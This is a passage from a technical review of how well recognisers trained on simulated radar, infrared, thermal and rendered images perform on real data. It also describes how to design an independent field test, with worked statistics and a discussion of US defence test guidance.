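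To check whether MOCEM was just a bad simulator, Camus and colleagues returned to SAMPLE and made its test slightly harder. They undid the centring of the real images and added real images of other variants of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. The best of the earlier methods now reached only 49%, or 66% with random shifts, although the simulations still matched most of the vehicles. The earlier 95% therefore depended heavily on knowing the test vehicles and their positions in advance.

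### How the MOCEM result rose from 24% to 75%

Camus and colleagues then developed ADASCA, a training method for simulations that don't match real images. It combines domain randomisation with adversarial training. Domain randomisation varies the renderings so widely that real images should fall within the variation. Each time it uses a training image, ADASCA picks a new resolution, background brightness, noise level and vehicle position, and deletes some of the brightest points on the vehicle. In adversarial training, the computer works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and trains the network on the result with the correct label. A network trained this way can't rely on small details, which are what a simulation is most likely to get wrong.

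Adding the parts one by one shows how much each contributed on MSTAR:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 24% |
| with random shifts | 43% |
| with other randomisation | 50% |
| with adversarial training | 67% |
| with a larger network, DenseNet121 | 73% |
| with ten networks averaged | 74% |
| with 20 shifted copies of each test image averaged | 75% |

The first two figures are for a background brightness that happened to be close to the real one. With a darker background, they were 19% and 26%. A developer without field images would not know which brightness to choose, so randomisation is worth more than the seven points shown in the table.

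Accuracy varied widely between classes. ADASCA correctly recognised 96% of the images of one self-propelled gun but only 48% of those of the BRDM-2 scout car. Camus and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed between 74.4% and 76.2% over a million combinations of networks. All the combinations drew on the same 50 networks and the same test images, so the narrow range shows that luck in training mattered little, but not how accurate recognition would be with another radar or in another place.

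Networks trained on real MSTAR images reach about 95%, but that test is favourable too, since the training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground. Camus and colleagues trained an established network on real images with only one variant each of the T-72 and the BMP-2. Accuracy on the T-72 was 93% for the variant in the training set and 72% for the others. For the BMP-2 it fell from 80% to 68%. ADASCA, trained without any real images, scored 77% on the T-72 and 80% on the BMP-2. These results don't show that simulated images are better, because the two approaches also used different networks and training methods. Camus and colleagues did not train their own method on the real images, which would have been a fair comparison.

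*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* reports that Delhommé and colleagues (2025) also trained networks on MOCEM images and reached almost 71%. The real benchmark is the same as for the 75% result, and the main difference is how the researchers varied the training images. MOCEM represents a vehicle as a list of thousands of reflecting points and surfaces. Delhommé and colleagues varied the physical properties of such reflectors, while ADASCA mostly varies the sensor, the background and the position, and adds adversarial training. A four-point difference between separate studies is weak evidence that either approach is better, and a developer could use both.

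### Newer simulators and the ground under the vehicle

Both figures are now out of date. *Combining SAR Simulators* reports 81% for MOCEM with an improved ADASCA, which accounts for reflectors between pixel centres. The same training method reached 86% with images from a new simulator, Salsa, and 88% with images from both simulators.

The researchers used the same vehicle models, materials and training method for both simulators, which makes the comparison unusually clean. MOCEM searches the shape of the vehicle for known types of reflector, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa follows rays as they bounce between surfaces, up to five times in this study. That difference alone accounted for almost six points. The gain from combining the simulators is less certain, because it amounts to about 50 of the 3,203 test images and some of it may come from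 having more training images.

Many of the remaining errors are confusions between similar vehicles. The combined system labelled 20% of the T-72 images as T-62, another tank of comparable size. If both labels count as "main battle tank", it classified 92% of the T-72 images correctly. The coarser label is enough for some uses, and a developer who offers only that label can truthfully report a higher figure.

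Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, looked at one cause of the remaining gap, the echoes that bounce between a vehicle and the ground. They made eleven versions of the training set that differed only in the ground:

| Simulated ground | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 78% |
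| Perfectly flat | 79% |
| Nine rough surfaces, one at a time | 82% to 86% |
| All nine rough surfaces mixed, five networks averaged | 87% |

The best single surface resembled moderately rough bare soil, but a developer could only identify it by testing on the real images. Mixing all nine surfaces worked as well without that testing. MSTAR can't show whether the mixture also helps on other ground because, as far as the researchers know, all its vehicles stood on the same field. To test this, they used new simulated images, altered to imitate the gap to reality. The average score was 94%, about seven points higher than on the real images, so the synthetic test gave too favourable a figure even with those alterations.

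The same study found little benefit from very detailed ray tracing. Using a hundred times fewer rays cut the time to simulate 21,600 images from about seven hours to seven minutes without lowering accuracy. Accuracy was still almost 80% with ten thousand times fewer rays, but fell to 42% at the next reduction. Within these limits, the ground and the training method mattered more than ray density.

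Scalian DS makes both simulators, and its employees wrote these papers, the later ones with staff of the French defence ministry. They have tested on the same MSTAR images since 2022. When a team improves its method over several years against one set of images, some of the improvement may be specific to that set. *Combining SAR Simulators* mentions a blind study in which the team had never seen the real test data, which came from a different radar and showed different vehicles. The results were reportedly similar. This would be better evidence than any of the MSTAR results, but the paper gives no figures.

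### Finding vehicles in a radar scene

In all of these tests, the recogniser received a small image of one vehicle. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* describes the harder task of finding vehicles in a larger scene, though without having to name them. The researchers inserted simulated vehicles into 160 real radar backgrounds for training. For the main test, they cut real vehicles out of MSTAR images and inserted them into 20 other real backgrounds.

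RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, reached an average precision of 91% when a box counted as correct at 25% overlap, and 83% at the usual 50%. Faster R-CNN reached 89% and 49% at the same thresholds. The researchers argue that the usual threshold is too strict for small objects, where an error of a few pixels changes the overlap considerably. Their argument is reasonable if the system only has to draw an operator's attention to a spot, but a figure of "about 90%" can't be interpreted without the overlap threshold.

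Because the vehicles in the test images had been pasted in, the detectors might have been recognising traces of the pasting. In a further test, the researchers joined small MSTAR images into patchworks, so that each vehicle kept its original surroundings. RetinaNet still reached 85% at the lenient threshold and Faster R-CNN 98%, so they are unlikely to have relied mainly on traces of pasting. However, the patchworks were easier in another way because they contained no buildings or trees. None of these tests used a complete radar scene recorded with the vehicles in it.

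### Vehicles in infrared

One infrared study is often cited as proof that simulation works. In *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, d’Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019) trained a compact CNN with about 130,000 parameters on simulated mid-wave infrared images of vehicles, then tested it on 40,000 real images from SENSIAC, a US collection of infrared video. They compared three levels of simulation. The crudest had uniform hot spots on simple vehicle models. The next had better models and let heat spread across each surface. For the best, they corrected the heat patterns using real infrared images and temperatures measured on real vehicles.

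Performance on the real images generally improved with the simulation, but the paper gives only differences, never an absolute score. One set of figures shows how many points each network gained with better simulation. Another shows how far each was ahead of a reference network from earlier work. If the first set is in percentage points and the second in relative per cent, the missing scores follow. Let *r* be the reference network's score after training on the crudest images. The compact network was 11.25% ahead at that stage. With the best images, it gained 14.67 points, the reference network gained 8.43, and the lead was 19.54%:

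$$1.1125\,r + 14.67 = 1.1954\,(r + 8.43)$$

This gives *r* ≈ 55.4, and the figures for the middle level of simulation give the same value. The compact network would then have identified the vehicle correctly in about 62% of the real images after training on the crudest simulation and in about 76% after training on the best. For the broad category (tank, armoured car or truck), the same calculation gives 69% and 87%. These values are inferred, and although most of the printed figures for other methods fit them, a few don't.

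Greater realism explains only part of the 14-point gain. The crudest training set left out one of the trucks in the real test, so a network trained on it could never identify that truck. The middle and best sets have the same vehicles and scenes, so the gain of about eight points between them is a better estimate of how much the corrected heat patterns helped. Making those corrections required real measurements. A person had also drawn a box around each vehicle in the test images, so the network never had to find the vehicles itself. The researchers tested misplaced boxes on simulated images, so the scores above 80% that they report for that test do not show how well the network would cope with misplaced boxes in real images.

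Results also varied between training runs. Over ten runs, the share of vehicles correctly named had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points with one common type of network unit and about three with the type the researchers preferred. They reported the best of at least ten runs for each network, so a developer who trains once should expect a lower score.

### Drones in thermal images

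Liiv and colleagues tested whether synthetic images can replace real ones or only supplement them. All their detectors had already learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then compared three training protocols:

- Train on 20,000 synthetic thermal images of drones, then fine-tune on 100 real ones.
- Add 19,875 colour photographs of birds to the synthetic images, then fine-tune on 100 real thermal images of drones and 100 of birds.
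- Train on the 100 real thermal images of drones only.

Liiv and colleagues tested the detectors on 3,000 real thermal images and scored them by mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, a much stricter measure than AP50. The best detector, the large version of the RF-DETR transformer, scored 0.713 with the first protocol and 0.723 with the second. They did not repeat the training, and given the variation between runs in the SENSIAC study, a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that the second protocol is better.

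Before fine-tuning, Faster R-CNN was the only detector that did better when trained on the synthetic images than when trained on only 100 real thermal images. But every detector did better when trained on the synthetic images and then the 100 real ones than when trained on the 100 real ones alone.

The largest improvement was for Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.012 when trained on the 100 real images alone and gained 0.352 from synthetic pre-training. However, training on the real images alone made only about 210 weight updates (seven batches of up to 16 images, over 30 passes), while pre-training on 20,000 images allowed more than 37,000. The baseline may have trained too briefly, in which case part of the gain came from the extra training rather than the content of the synthetic images.

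Every test image contains exactly one drone and no birds, so the test can't show how often a detector reports a drone in an empty sky, or whether training on the bird images made it ignore birds. One public dataset supplied both fine-tuning and test images, so the detectors may have already seen images from some of the cameras in the test.

### Can similarity to real images predict performance?

Liiv and colleagues also measured how closely each training set resembled the test set, to see whether this would explain the results. They passed the images through DINOv2, a large network trained on general images, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Their distance measure compares these features:

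$$D = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are images from the training set, *y* and *y′* are real test images, *k* measures how similar two images' features are, and the bars stand for averages over many pairs. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and *D* is zero. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different kinds of image a set contains. The score is 1 for a hundred copies of one image and 100 for a hundred completely different images.

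The synthetic images were far more varied than the real ones, almost entirely because their backgrounds varied more. When cut out of the images, the synthetic drones were about as varied as real drones, but their features were far from those of real drones. The 100 real images were much closer to the test set. This agrees with the finding that the synthetic images alone did worse, and it shows that their variety didn't make up for the wrong appearance.

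The birds are an exception to this pattern. Adding colour photographs of them moved the training set further from the test set but improved the score before fine-tuning for every type of detector. Liiv and colleagues suspect that the shapes of birds helped the detectors learn the shapes of drones. A developer choosing between the two training sets by distance would have picked the worse one. Liiv and colleagues consider the measure a useful diagnostic but had too few training sets to test for a correlation. At present, a large distance is a good reason to investigate, but a test on labelled field images is still necessary even when the distance is small.

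### People in street video

The best-known result on detecting people in visible light seems to favour rendered training images over real ones. In *MOTSynth*, Fabbri, Brasó and colleagues (2021) trained pedestrian detectors on scenes rendered with the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. These detectors did better on MOTChallenge, a benchmark of real street video, than detectors trained on the real photographs in COCO.

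COCO was a weak baseline for this test because its images and labels both differ from MOTChallenge's. COCO's photographs come from a photo-sharing site and show all kinds of everyday scenes, often with a few people close to the camera. MOTChallenge shows crowded streets where people are small and partly hide one another, and MOTSynth's game scenes imitate such streets. MOTChallenge boxes also cover the whole person, including hidden parts, while COCO boxes cover only what is visible. If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, a perfect COCO-style box overlaps the MOTChallenge box by only about 50%, and the detector may get no credit for finding the person.

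The experiment compared rendered images that resembled the test images with real images that did not. It shows that suitable content can matter more than whether the images are real, which is useful when the only real images available come from somewhere else. It does not show that rendered images work better than real images from the place of use. Ljungqvist and colleagues compared images from the same game with real images from the same driving collection as the test, and the detector trained on the real images performed much better.

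### What separates the good results from the bad

The strongest results come from tests in which the developer knew in advance what the recogniser would see. Such tests are sometimes fair. A factory that makes its own parts has their exact drawings, and it can fix the camera in place and keep the lighting constant. Simulations that copy the objects, as SAMPLE's do, are realistic there. They are much less realistic for a search team that can't know what a missing person is wearing or where the person is lying. An assessor should first ask which of these situations the developer's test resembles.

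When the simulations don't match the objects, the training method makes the largest difference. On MSTAR, changing the method while keeping the same simulator changed accuracy by about 50 percentage points, while changing the simulator or the ground changed it by six to nine. The gain came from methods that kept the network from relying on details the simulation had got wrong. But the SAMPLE recipe also aimed at robustness and failed on MSTAR, so a method that worked on one simulation needs testing again on the next.

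Models described as "trained only on synthetic data" have often benefited from real data in other ways. The drone detectors were pretrained on COCO, the radar detectors were trained on real backgrounds, and the best SENSIAC simulation used measured temperatures. These are legitimate uses of real data, but a user who lacks the same data should not expect the same result.

The table lists the main experiments. Its percentages are not a ranking, because the tasks and measures differ.

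| Experiment | Training images | Real data used | Model | Real test images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | 806 simulated radar images (SAMPLE) | Photographs and notes of the test vehicles, for the simulations | ResNet18, several averaged | 539 from SAMPLE | Almost 95% accuracy |
| Camus and colleagues, SAMPLE recipe | 21,600 from MOCEM | No radar images | ResNet18 | 3,203 from MSTAR | 20%, or 31% with random shifts |
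| Delhommé and colleagues | MOCEM, with varied reflectors | No radar images | Trained classifier | MSTAR | Almost 71% |
| Camus and colleagues, ADASCA | 21,600 from MOCEM | No radar images | DenseNet121, ten averaged | 3,203 from MSTAR | 75% |
| *Combining SAR Simulators* | MOCEM, Salsa or both | No radar images | Improved ADASCA | MSTAR | 81%, 86% or 88% |
| Camus, Monteux and colleagues | Salsa, nine kinds of ground | No radar images | DenseNet121, five averaged | 3,203 from MSTAR | 87% |
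| *Hybrid Datasets* | Simulated vehicles in real scenes | 160 radar backgrounds | RetinaNet | Real vehicles pasted into 20 real backgrounds | AP 83% at 50% overlap, 91% at 25% |
| d’Acremont and colleagues | 18,944 simulated infrared images | Infrared images and temperatures, for the simulations | Compact CNN | 40,000 from SENSIAC | About 76% accuracy (inferred) |
| Liiv and colleagues, first protocol | 20,000 synthetic thermal images | COCO, then 100 thermal images | RF-DETR, large | 3,000 thermal images | mAP 0.713, averaged over 50% to 95% overlap |
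| Fabbri and colleagues | Street scenes from a video game | No MOTChallenge video in this comparison | Pedestrian detectors | MOTChallenge street video | Better than training on COCO |

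## Designing a field test that can reveal the gap

A field test measures a finished recogniser on real images from the sensor and conditions of use. The tester should do seven things, in this order:

1. Write down the operating conditions.
2. Name the errors that matter and what they cost.
3. Collect real images independently of the developer.
4. Divide the images by condition.
5. Freeze the model and its threshold.
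6. Run the test once.
7. Report each condition separately.

The order matters because people make different choices once they have seen a score. A tester who writes down the operating conditions after learning that a recogniser fails in fog will be tempted to leave fog out.

Suppose a mountain rescue service is considering a drone with an LWIR camera and a recogniser that marks people on open hillsides. The developer trained the recogniser mostly on renderings and reports 98% recall on renderings kept out of training. The service wants to know what recall to expect on its own hills.

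### Operating conditions and errors

A description of operating conditions such as "mountain searches by day and night" is too vague to test. A usable description gives the camera and its settings, the flying height, the months and hours of operation, the lowest visibility and the types of ground. It also describes the people the drone should find, who may be walking, sitting in a survival bag or lying half under a rock. The rescuers should write it, because the developer has an interest in describing conditions that the recogniser already handles. If they can neither find nor stage a condition, such as deep fresh snow, they should list it as untested.

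The next step is to define the errors, which are missing a person, who may then die, and making a false report, which wastes time. False reports are easy to underestimate when people are rare. Suppose a search produces 10,000 image windows (patches of ground checked one by one) and 10 of them contain a person. With a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the recogniser makes about 9.5 correct reports and 100 false ones, so its precision is only about 9%. At a false alarm rate of 3%, there are about 300 false reports and precision falls to about 3%.

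In general, if a share π of the windows contain a person, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false alarm rate per empty window, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If half the windows in a test contain people, the same recogniser, with its 1% false alarm rate, has a precision of 99%. Rescuers can't use that figure unless they recalculate it for the share of windows they expect to contain people. For half the reports in the search to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

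Whether 100 false reports are too many depends on how long each one takes to check. An operator who can dismiss each one on a screen in ten seconds will spend about 17 minutes on them, while a team that has to walk for half an hour to check each one will spend 50 hours.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a recogniser that never reports anyone classifies 99.9% of these windows correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless. The guidebook uses the term "giraffing" for the error in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes where there are none. The test needs plenty of empty hillside to reveal the same error with people.

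Before the test, the rescuers should also write down the lowest recall and the highest false alarm rate they could accept. If they wait until afterwards, they may settle for whatever the recogniser achieved.

### How many trials the test needs

For recall, a trial is one real person whom the recogniser could have found. Suppose it finds all of them. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

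$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the recogniser misses nothing in 300 trials, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to 473.

A recall figure is incomplete without the number of trials. One miss in 20 trials and 15 misses in 300 both give a recall of 95%, but the upper bound on the true miss rate is about 22% in the first case and just under 8% in the second.

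The same calculation applies to false alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 independent empty windows with no false reports. Any flight over a hillside produces thousands of empty windows, but windows from the same flight are not independent.

### Why video frames are not independent

Suppose the service films 100 clips of 30 frames, each showing a volunteer on a hillside. That makes 3,000 frames, but if a rock hides the volunteer's legs in one frame, it probably hides them in the next one too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is the denominator in this formula:

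$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the recogniser always gets every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong. For a recogniser that misses 10% of frames overall, ρ = 0.5 means that if it misses one frame, it has a 55% chance of missing any other frame in that clip.

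With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 194 independent trials. If the recogniser misses none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.5%, not 0.1%. Even this is optimistic, because a tester who has seen no misses can't estimate ρ from the results. The safe choice is to count each clip as one trial, which gives a bound of 3%.

Making each clip longer barely helps. With 300 frames per clip, the 30,000 frames in total would be worth only about 199 trials. Filming twice as many clips of the original length would give 387.

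For a search, it is often more useful to count each flight past a person as one trial, which succeeds if the drone reports them at least once. The tester must then count false reports over whole flights too, since a warm boulder that stays in view for 30 frames has 30 chances to cause one.

Clips can also resemble each other because they show the same hill, day or person. Camus and colleagues tested networks on a T-72 tank that was missing from the real training images. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 84%, depending on which of MSTAR's three T-72s they used for training and which for testing. Taking more images of the same three tanks would not show how well the network recognises a fourth. A test report should therefore give the number of different objects, sites and days as well as the number of images.

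### Collecting the images

Someone with no stake in the result should collect the images at sites new to the developer, using the same camera, settings and video compression as in a real search. The tester should record the time, place, weather and camera settings for each flight, so they can later check whether a test image is too closely related to a training image.

Volunteers should vary in clothing, posture and how much of them is visible. The test should also simulate the time a missing person has spent outside. If someone lay down five minutes ago, the surface of their coat may be warmer than if they had been out all night, which would make them stand out more in a thermal image.

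Annotators who work only from the images will leave out anyone they can't see, so measured recall won't fall when the recogniser misses those people. Satellite positioning devices on the volunteers solve this problem. The tester can then decide, by a rule written beforehand, whether a person behind a boulder counts. Annotators should not see the recogniser's output, because they may accept its boxes and overlook the people it missed.

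To measure the false alarm rate, the service needs long, unselected recordings of ordinary ground, which should include objects that could be mistaken for targets, such as sheep, sunlit boulders and recently abandoned campfires. If someone deletes parts that seem uninteresting or keeps only tidy scenes, the measured rate will be too low.

The service also needs a smaller set of real images from other days and sites, which the developer may use to choose the threshold. Those images can't be part of the test.

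### Dividing the images by condition

Before anyone runs the recogniser, the tester assigns every image to a condition, such as "clear, bare ground" or "fog, bare ground". Otherwise the tester might exclude an image for thick fog only because the recogniser missed a person in it.

An average over all conditions can hide a failure. Suppose 90% of the images come from clear days, where recall is 95%, and the rest come from days with fog or rain, where recall is 50%. If each image shows one person, the average recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. With 400 independent trials, the results would look like this:

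| Condition | People present | People found | Recall | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 360 | 342 | 95% | 93% |
| Fog or rain | 40 | 20 | 50% | 36% |
| All images | 400 | 362 | 90.5% | 88% |

The average in the last row doesn't describe any actual search, although it looks good and precise. The drone has about an even chance of finding a person lost in fog, and 40 trials are too few to rule out a chance only slightly above one in three. The average also depends on the weather during the test. If half the searches take place in fog or rain, which is plausible because people get lost in bad weather, the same recogniser's average recall is 72.5%.

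It is therefore better to collect enough trials in every important condition than to simply match test images to how often each condition occurs. The test report should give the result for each condition, plus an average for the expected mix if anyone needs one.

The number of conditions grows quickly, however. Three levels each of visibility, ground, flying height, time of day and posture give 243 combinations, or 72,900 trials with 300 people in each. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI systems under realistic conditions, mentions combinatorial testing, a systematic way to cover interactions between inputs. About a dozen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of levels, such as fog with a person lying down. A few trials of each can expose a surprising failure but can't measure recall precisely, so the service should reserve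 its large samples for the conditions in which an error would matter most.

### Freezing, testing and reporting

Freezing the recogniser means fixing everything that affects its output, including the weights, the threshold, the image preprocessing, and the rule for deleting overlapping boxes. The tester can record a checksum of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The frozen version must be the one that will run on the drone, because developers often compress a network to fit on a small computer, which can shift its scores. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression.

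The tester then runs the recogniser once on all the images and keeps every result, including crashes and unreadable files. If the camera failed during a flight, the tester may exclude that flight only under a rule written before the test. Once the developer has seen which images the recogniser got wrong, those images are no use for testing the next version, because any change may fix only those images.

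The report should state the threshold, the results for each condition as counts with bounds, and the false alarms per hour of flight. To measure the gap, the tester can run the frozen recogniser at the same threshold on renderings of the same conditions. If recall is 98% on rendered clear days and 95% on real ones, the gap is 3 percentage points. If it is 96% in rendered fog and 50% in real fog, the gap is 46 points. A large gap in fog suggests that something is wrong with the rendered fog, which is more useful to the developer than a single low average.

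### How tests flatter a system

Most misleading tests are run honestly. Often, the system was trained or prepared using information about the test images, which researchers call leakage. In other cases, the test set leaves out what makes the task hard, or someone picked the best of many results.

A validation set is the set of images that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If it consists of renderings, a high validation score shows only that the recogniser can handle renderings. Developers cannot tell from the training process that it will do worse on real images, as the contrast between SAMPLE and MOCEM showed. Scoring the recogniser separately on real and rendered images reveals the problem, so an assessor should ask for both figures. Simulated test images have other uses, but Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that conclusions drawn from them are only as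 valid as the simulation.

If the same site or vehicle appears in both training and test images, the recogniser can succeed by memorising it. In the standard MSTAR test, the two sets share the same vehicles, positions and almost all viewing directions. They differ mainly in the radar's downward viewing angle, which was 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing. Randomly splitting a video's frames between the two sets makes the problem worse, because nearly every test frame then has a near-duplicate in the training set. Comparing the serial numbers, coordinates and recording times of both sets reveals the overlap. A further check is to retrain without one vehicle or site and test only on that one. If accuracy drops sharply, the original score depended on having that vehicle or site in the training set.

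Leakage can also happen when someone prepares the test images. Camus and colleagues point out that whoever lined up a SAMPLE test image with its simulated counterpart had to know which vehicle it showed, which is what the recogniser was supposed to work out. An assessor can detect this by asking for every processing step to be run on a new image without a label, because a step that relies on the label won't run.

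Tuning the threshold on the test images is harder to notice. Suppose a test includes 20 people, and the developer lowers the threshold until it is just below the lowest score that any of them received. Recall on the test is then guaranteed to be 100%. If the next person comes from the same conditions, the chance that they score lower than all 20 is 1 in 21, so the expected miss rate is about 5%. Recall or the false alarm rate will probably be worse on new images at the same threshold. A sign of this tuning is a threshold with no dated record from before the test, or an oddly specific one such as 0.4137.

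Leaving confusers out of a test makes the false alarm rate look too low. Suppose the recogniser reports a person in 1% of windows with plain ground but in 20% of windows with a sunlit boulder. A test on plain ground gives a false alarm rate of 1%. On a hillside where a tenth of the empty windows contain such a boulder, the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and precision in the earlier example falls from about 9% to about 3%. To find this fault before the first real search, an assessor can list what appears in the empty test images and compare it with a recording of an ordinary flight.

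Finally, the developer may have tested many models and reported the best. Suppose 20 models all have a true recall of 90%, and the developer tests each on 100 people. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 95%. On new images, that model's score tends to fall back towards 90%. This example assumes that the models make independent errors. Models tested on the same images tend to miss the same people, so the effect is usually smaller. An assessor should ask how many models the developer scored on the test set, including repeated training runs of the same design. The developer can choose between models on one set of real images and test only the winner on another.

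### Official test guidance

The two American documents are the most detailed official guidance for comparison. The Department of Defense manual took effect in December 2024 and is binding on the department's own programmes. The February 2025 guidebook advises government teams that test systems during development. (The department also published a *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September of that year.)

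The manual requires much of the procedure above. Testers must define the operational space, collect evidence for performance across all of it, and evaluate the consequences of errors. They must also withhold an independent test set from the developers, and each programme must appoint a trusted agent to help create and maintain the test sets. The guidebook adds that plans should allow testers to tell average behaviour from worst-case behaviour. Both documents say testers should have access to the training data, which they need to check for leakage. A civilian buyer should write the same right of access into the contract, since a developer may refuse it later.

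However, the manual allows the independent test set to contain "real data, synthetic data, or both". A set made entirely of renderings could therefore count as independent, but it could not reveal the gap between renderings and field images. Two other rules reduce this risk by requiring the set to represent operational conditions and test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic. An assessor can use this information to demand separate results for the real images.

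The rule on overlap is also weaker than it looks, because it only bars the independent set from having a "common instance" with the other sets, and two consecutive video frames are different instances. The manual does require plans to explain how the training and test data are related, including differences in their origin, and suggests measuring how dissimilar they are. It also calls for the independent set to include examples unlike the training data. A tester who follows all of these rules would probably notice the overlap, but checking only for duplicate files would miss it.

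The Department of Defense guidebook describes the common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the training data for testing and advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. This is a reasonable check for whether a model has memorised its training images, but it can't reveal a domain gap if the training set is rendered, because the test images are rendered too. Elsewhere, the guidebook warns that developers and operators usually don't know in advance which patterns in synthetic data a model will rely on, and advises them to watch for differences between the model's performance on real and synthetic inputs.

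A tester can freeze each version of the model and test it once on images that its developer has not seen. This is compatible with the manual, which is written for models that change and even allows for training during test events. The manual also suggests letting the independent set grow over time, which would supply new images for later versions.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Its approach relies on an "operational design domain", a description of the AI component's operating conditions. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), EASA specifies certain properties of this description but gives developers no guidance on its format or how to write it. Two developers could therefore describe the same conditions in very different detail,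 and the vaguer description would be easier to satisfy.

The American manual is similarly vague about sample size. It suggests that the independent test set, as it grows, should cover the operational space "with statistical significance" but doesn't specify how many images, objects or sites are needed. Testers therefore have to calculate these numbers themselves for each condition, correcting for related images.

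## Testing in rain, fog, darkness and cluttered scenes

Fog, rain and darkness each degrade an image in a different way, so a recogniser that works in one may fail in another. Knowing the physics helps a tester predict the errors and decide what to record with the images, such as the visibility in fog or the exposure time at night. Clutter surrounds the object with things that hide or resemble it, without degrading the image.

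### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light, mostly from the sky, into it. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, covers both effects:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

*I* is the brightness of pixel *x* in fog, *J* is its brightness in clear air and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. The share of the object's light that gets through, *t*, depends on the distance *d* and on β, which is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 5%, which is about 3/β. They call it fog when visibility is below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

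In fog with 150 m visibility, a pale truck that is 80 grey levels brighter than the ground in clear air would be only 29 levels brighter at a distance of 50 m, 11 at 100 m and 4 at 150 m. The recogniser's usual error is therefore to miss objects, starting with the distant ones. A recall figure for "fog" is hard to interpret unless the tester also gives the visibility and the distances to the objects.

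*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) used this law to add fog to clear photographs. Its software, Clear2Fog, uses a neural network to estimate the distance to every pixel from a single image. It takes the fog's brightness from parts of the scene more than 1,000 m away, then adjusts it to a neutral grey within a range measured on over 2,000 real foggy images.

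Researchers used Clear2Fog to add synthetic fog to about 270,000 daytime driving images from the Waymo Open Dataset. In one version of the training set, every image had a visibility of 150 m. Another version had five visibility levels between 50 and 300 m. Faster R-CNN detectors trained on either version scored an mAP of about 0.32 on synthetic fog with a visibility of 150 m. Detectors trained on clear images did noticeably worse in this fog than in clear weather.

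The advantage of fog training disappeared on real fog, in a test using 1,140 images from Seeing Through Fog, a separate public driving dataset. Mohamed and Huang also tested detectors trained on KITTI, an older driving dataset, and on Multifog KITTI, a foggy version of it made by other researchers.

| Training images | mAP on real fog (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Waymo, clear | 0.0653 ± 0.0006 |
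| Waymo, synthetic fog at 150 m | 0.0630 ± 0.0010 |
| Waymo, synthetic fog at 50 to 300 m | 0.0590 ± 0.0010 |
| KITTI, clear | 0.0603 ± 0.0032 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.0597 ± 0.0015 |

Neither kind of synthetic fog beat clear-weather training. A developer with only synthetic test images would have concluded that fog training helped.

All five scores are very low, but fog may not be the main reason. A detector trained on real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog scored 0.255 on a held-out part of the same set, so a detector could still find objects in the fog. The real images also came from a different camera and region than the Waymo images. Clear-weather images from the Seeing Through Fog cameras would have shown how much of the drop was due to fog, but the comparison did not include any.

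Mohamed and Huang suggest that errors in the estimated distances may have made the synthetic fog less useful. In their check on KITTI, about 81% of the estimates were within 25% of the measured distance. If the network estimates that the truck in the example above is 80 m away when it is really 100 m away, the truck keeps 16 grey levels of contrast instead of 11.

Two other differences follow from the method, although the study did not test their effect. The foggy images kept the labels of the clear ones. At a visibility of 50 m, less than a hundred-thousandth of the light from a car 200 m away gets through, but the car is still labelled, so the detector is trained to find it. In a synthetic test, failing to detect the same car counts as a miss.

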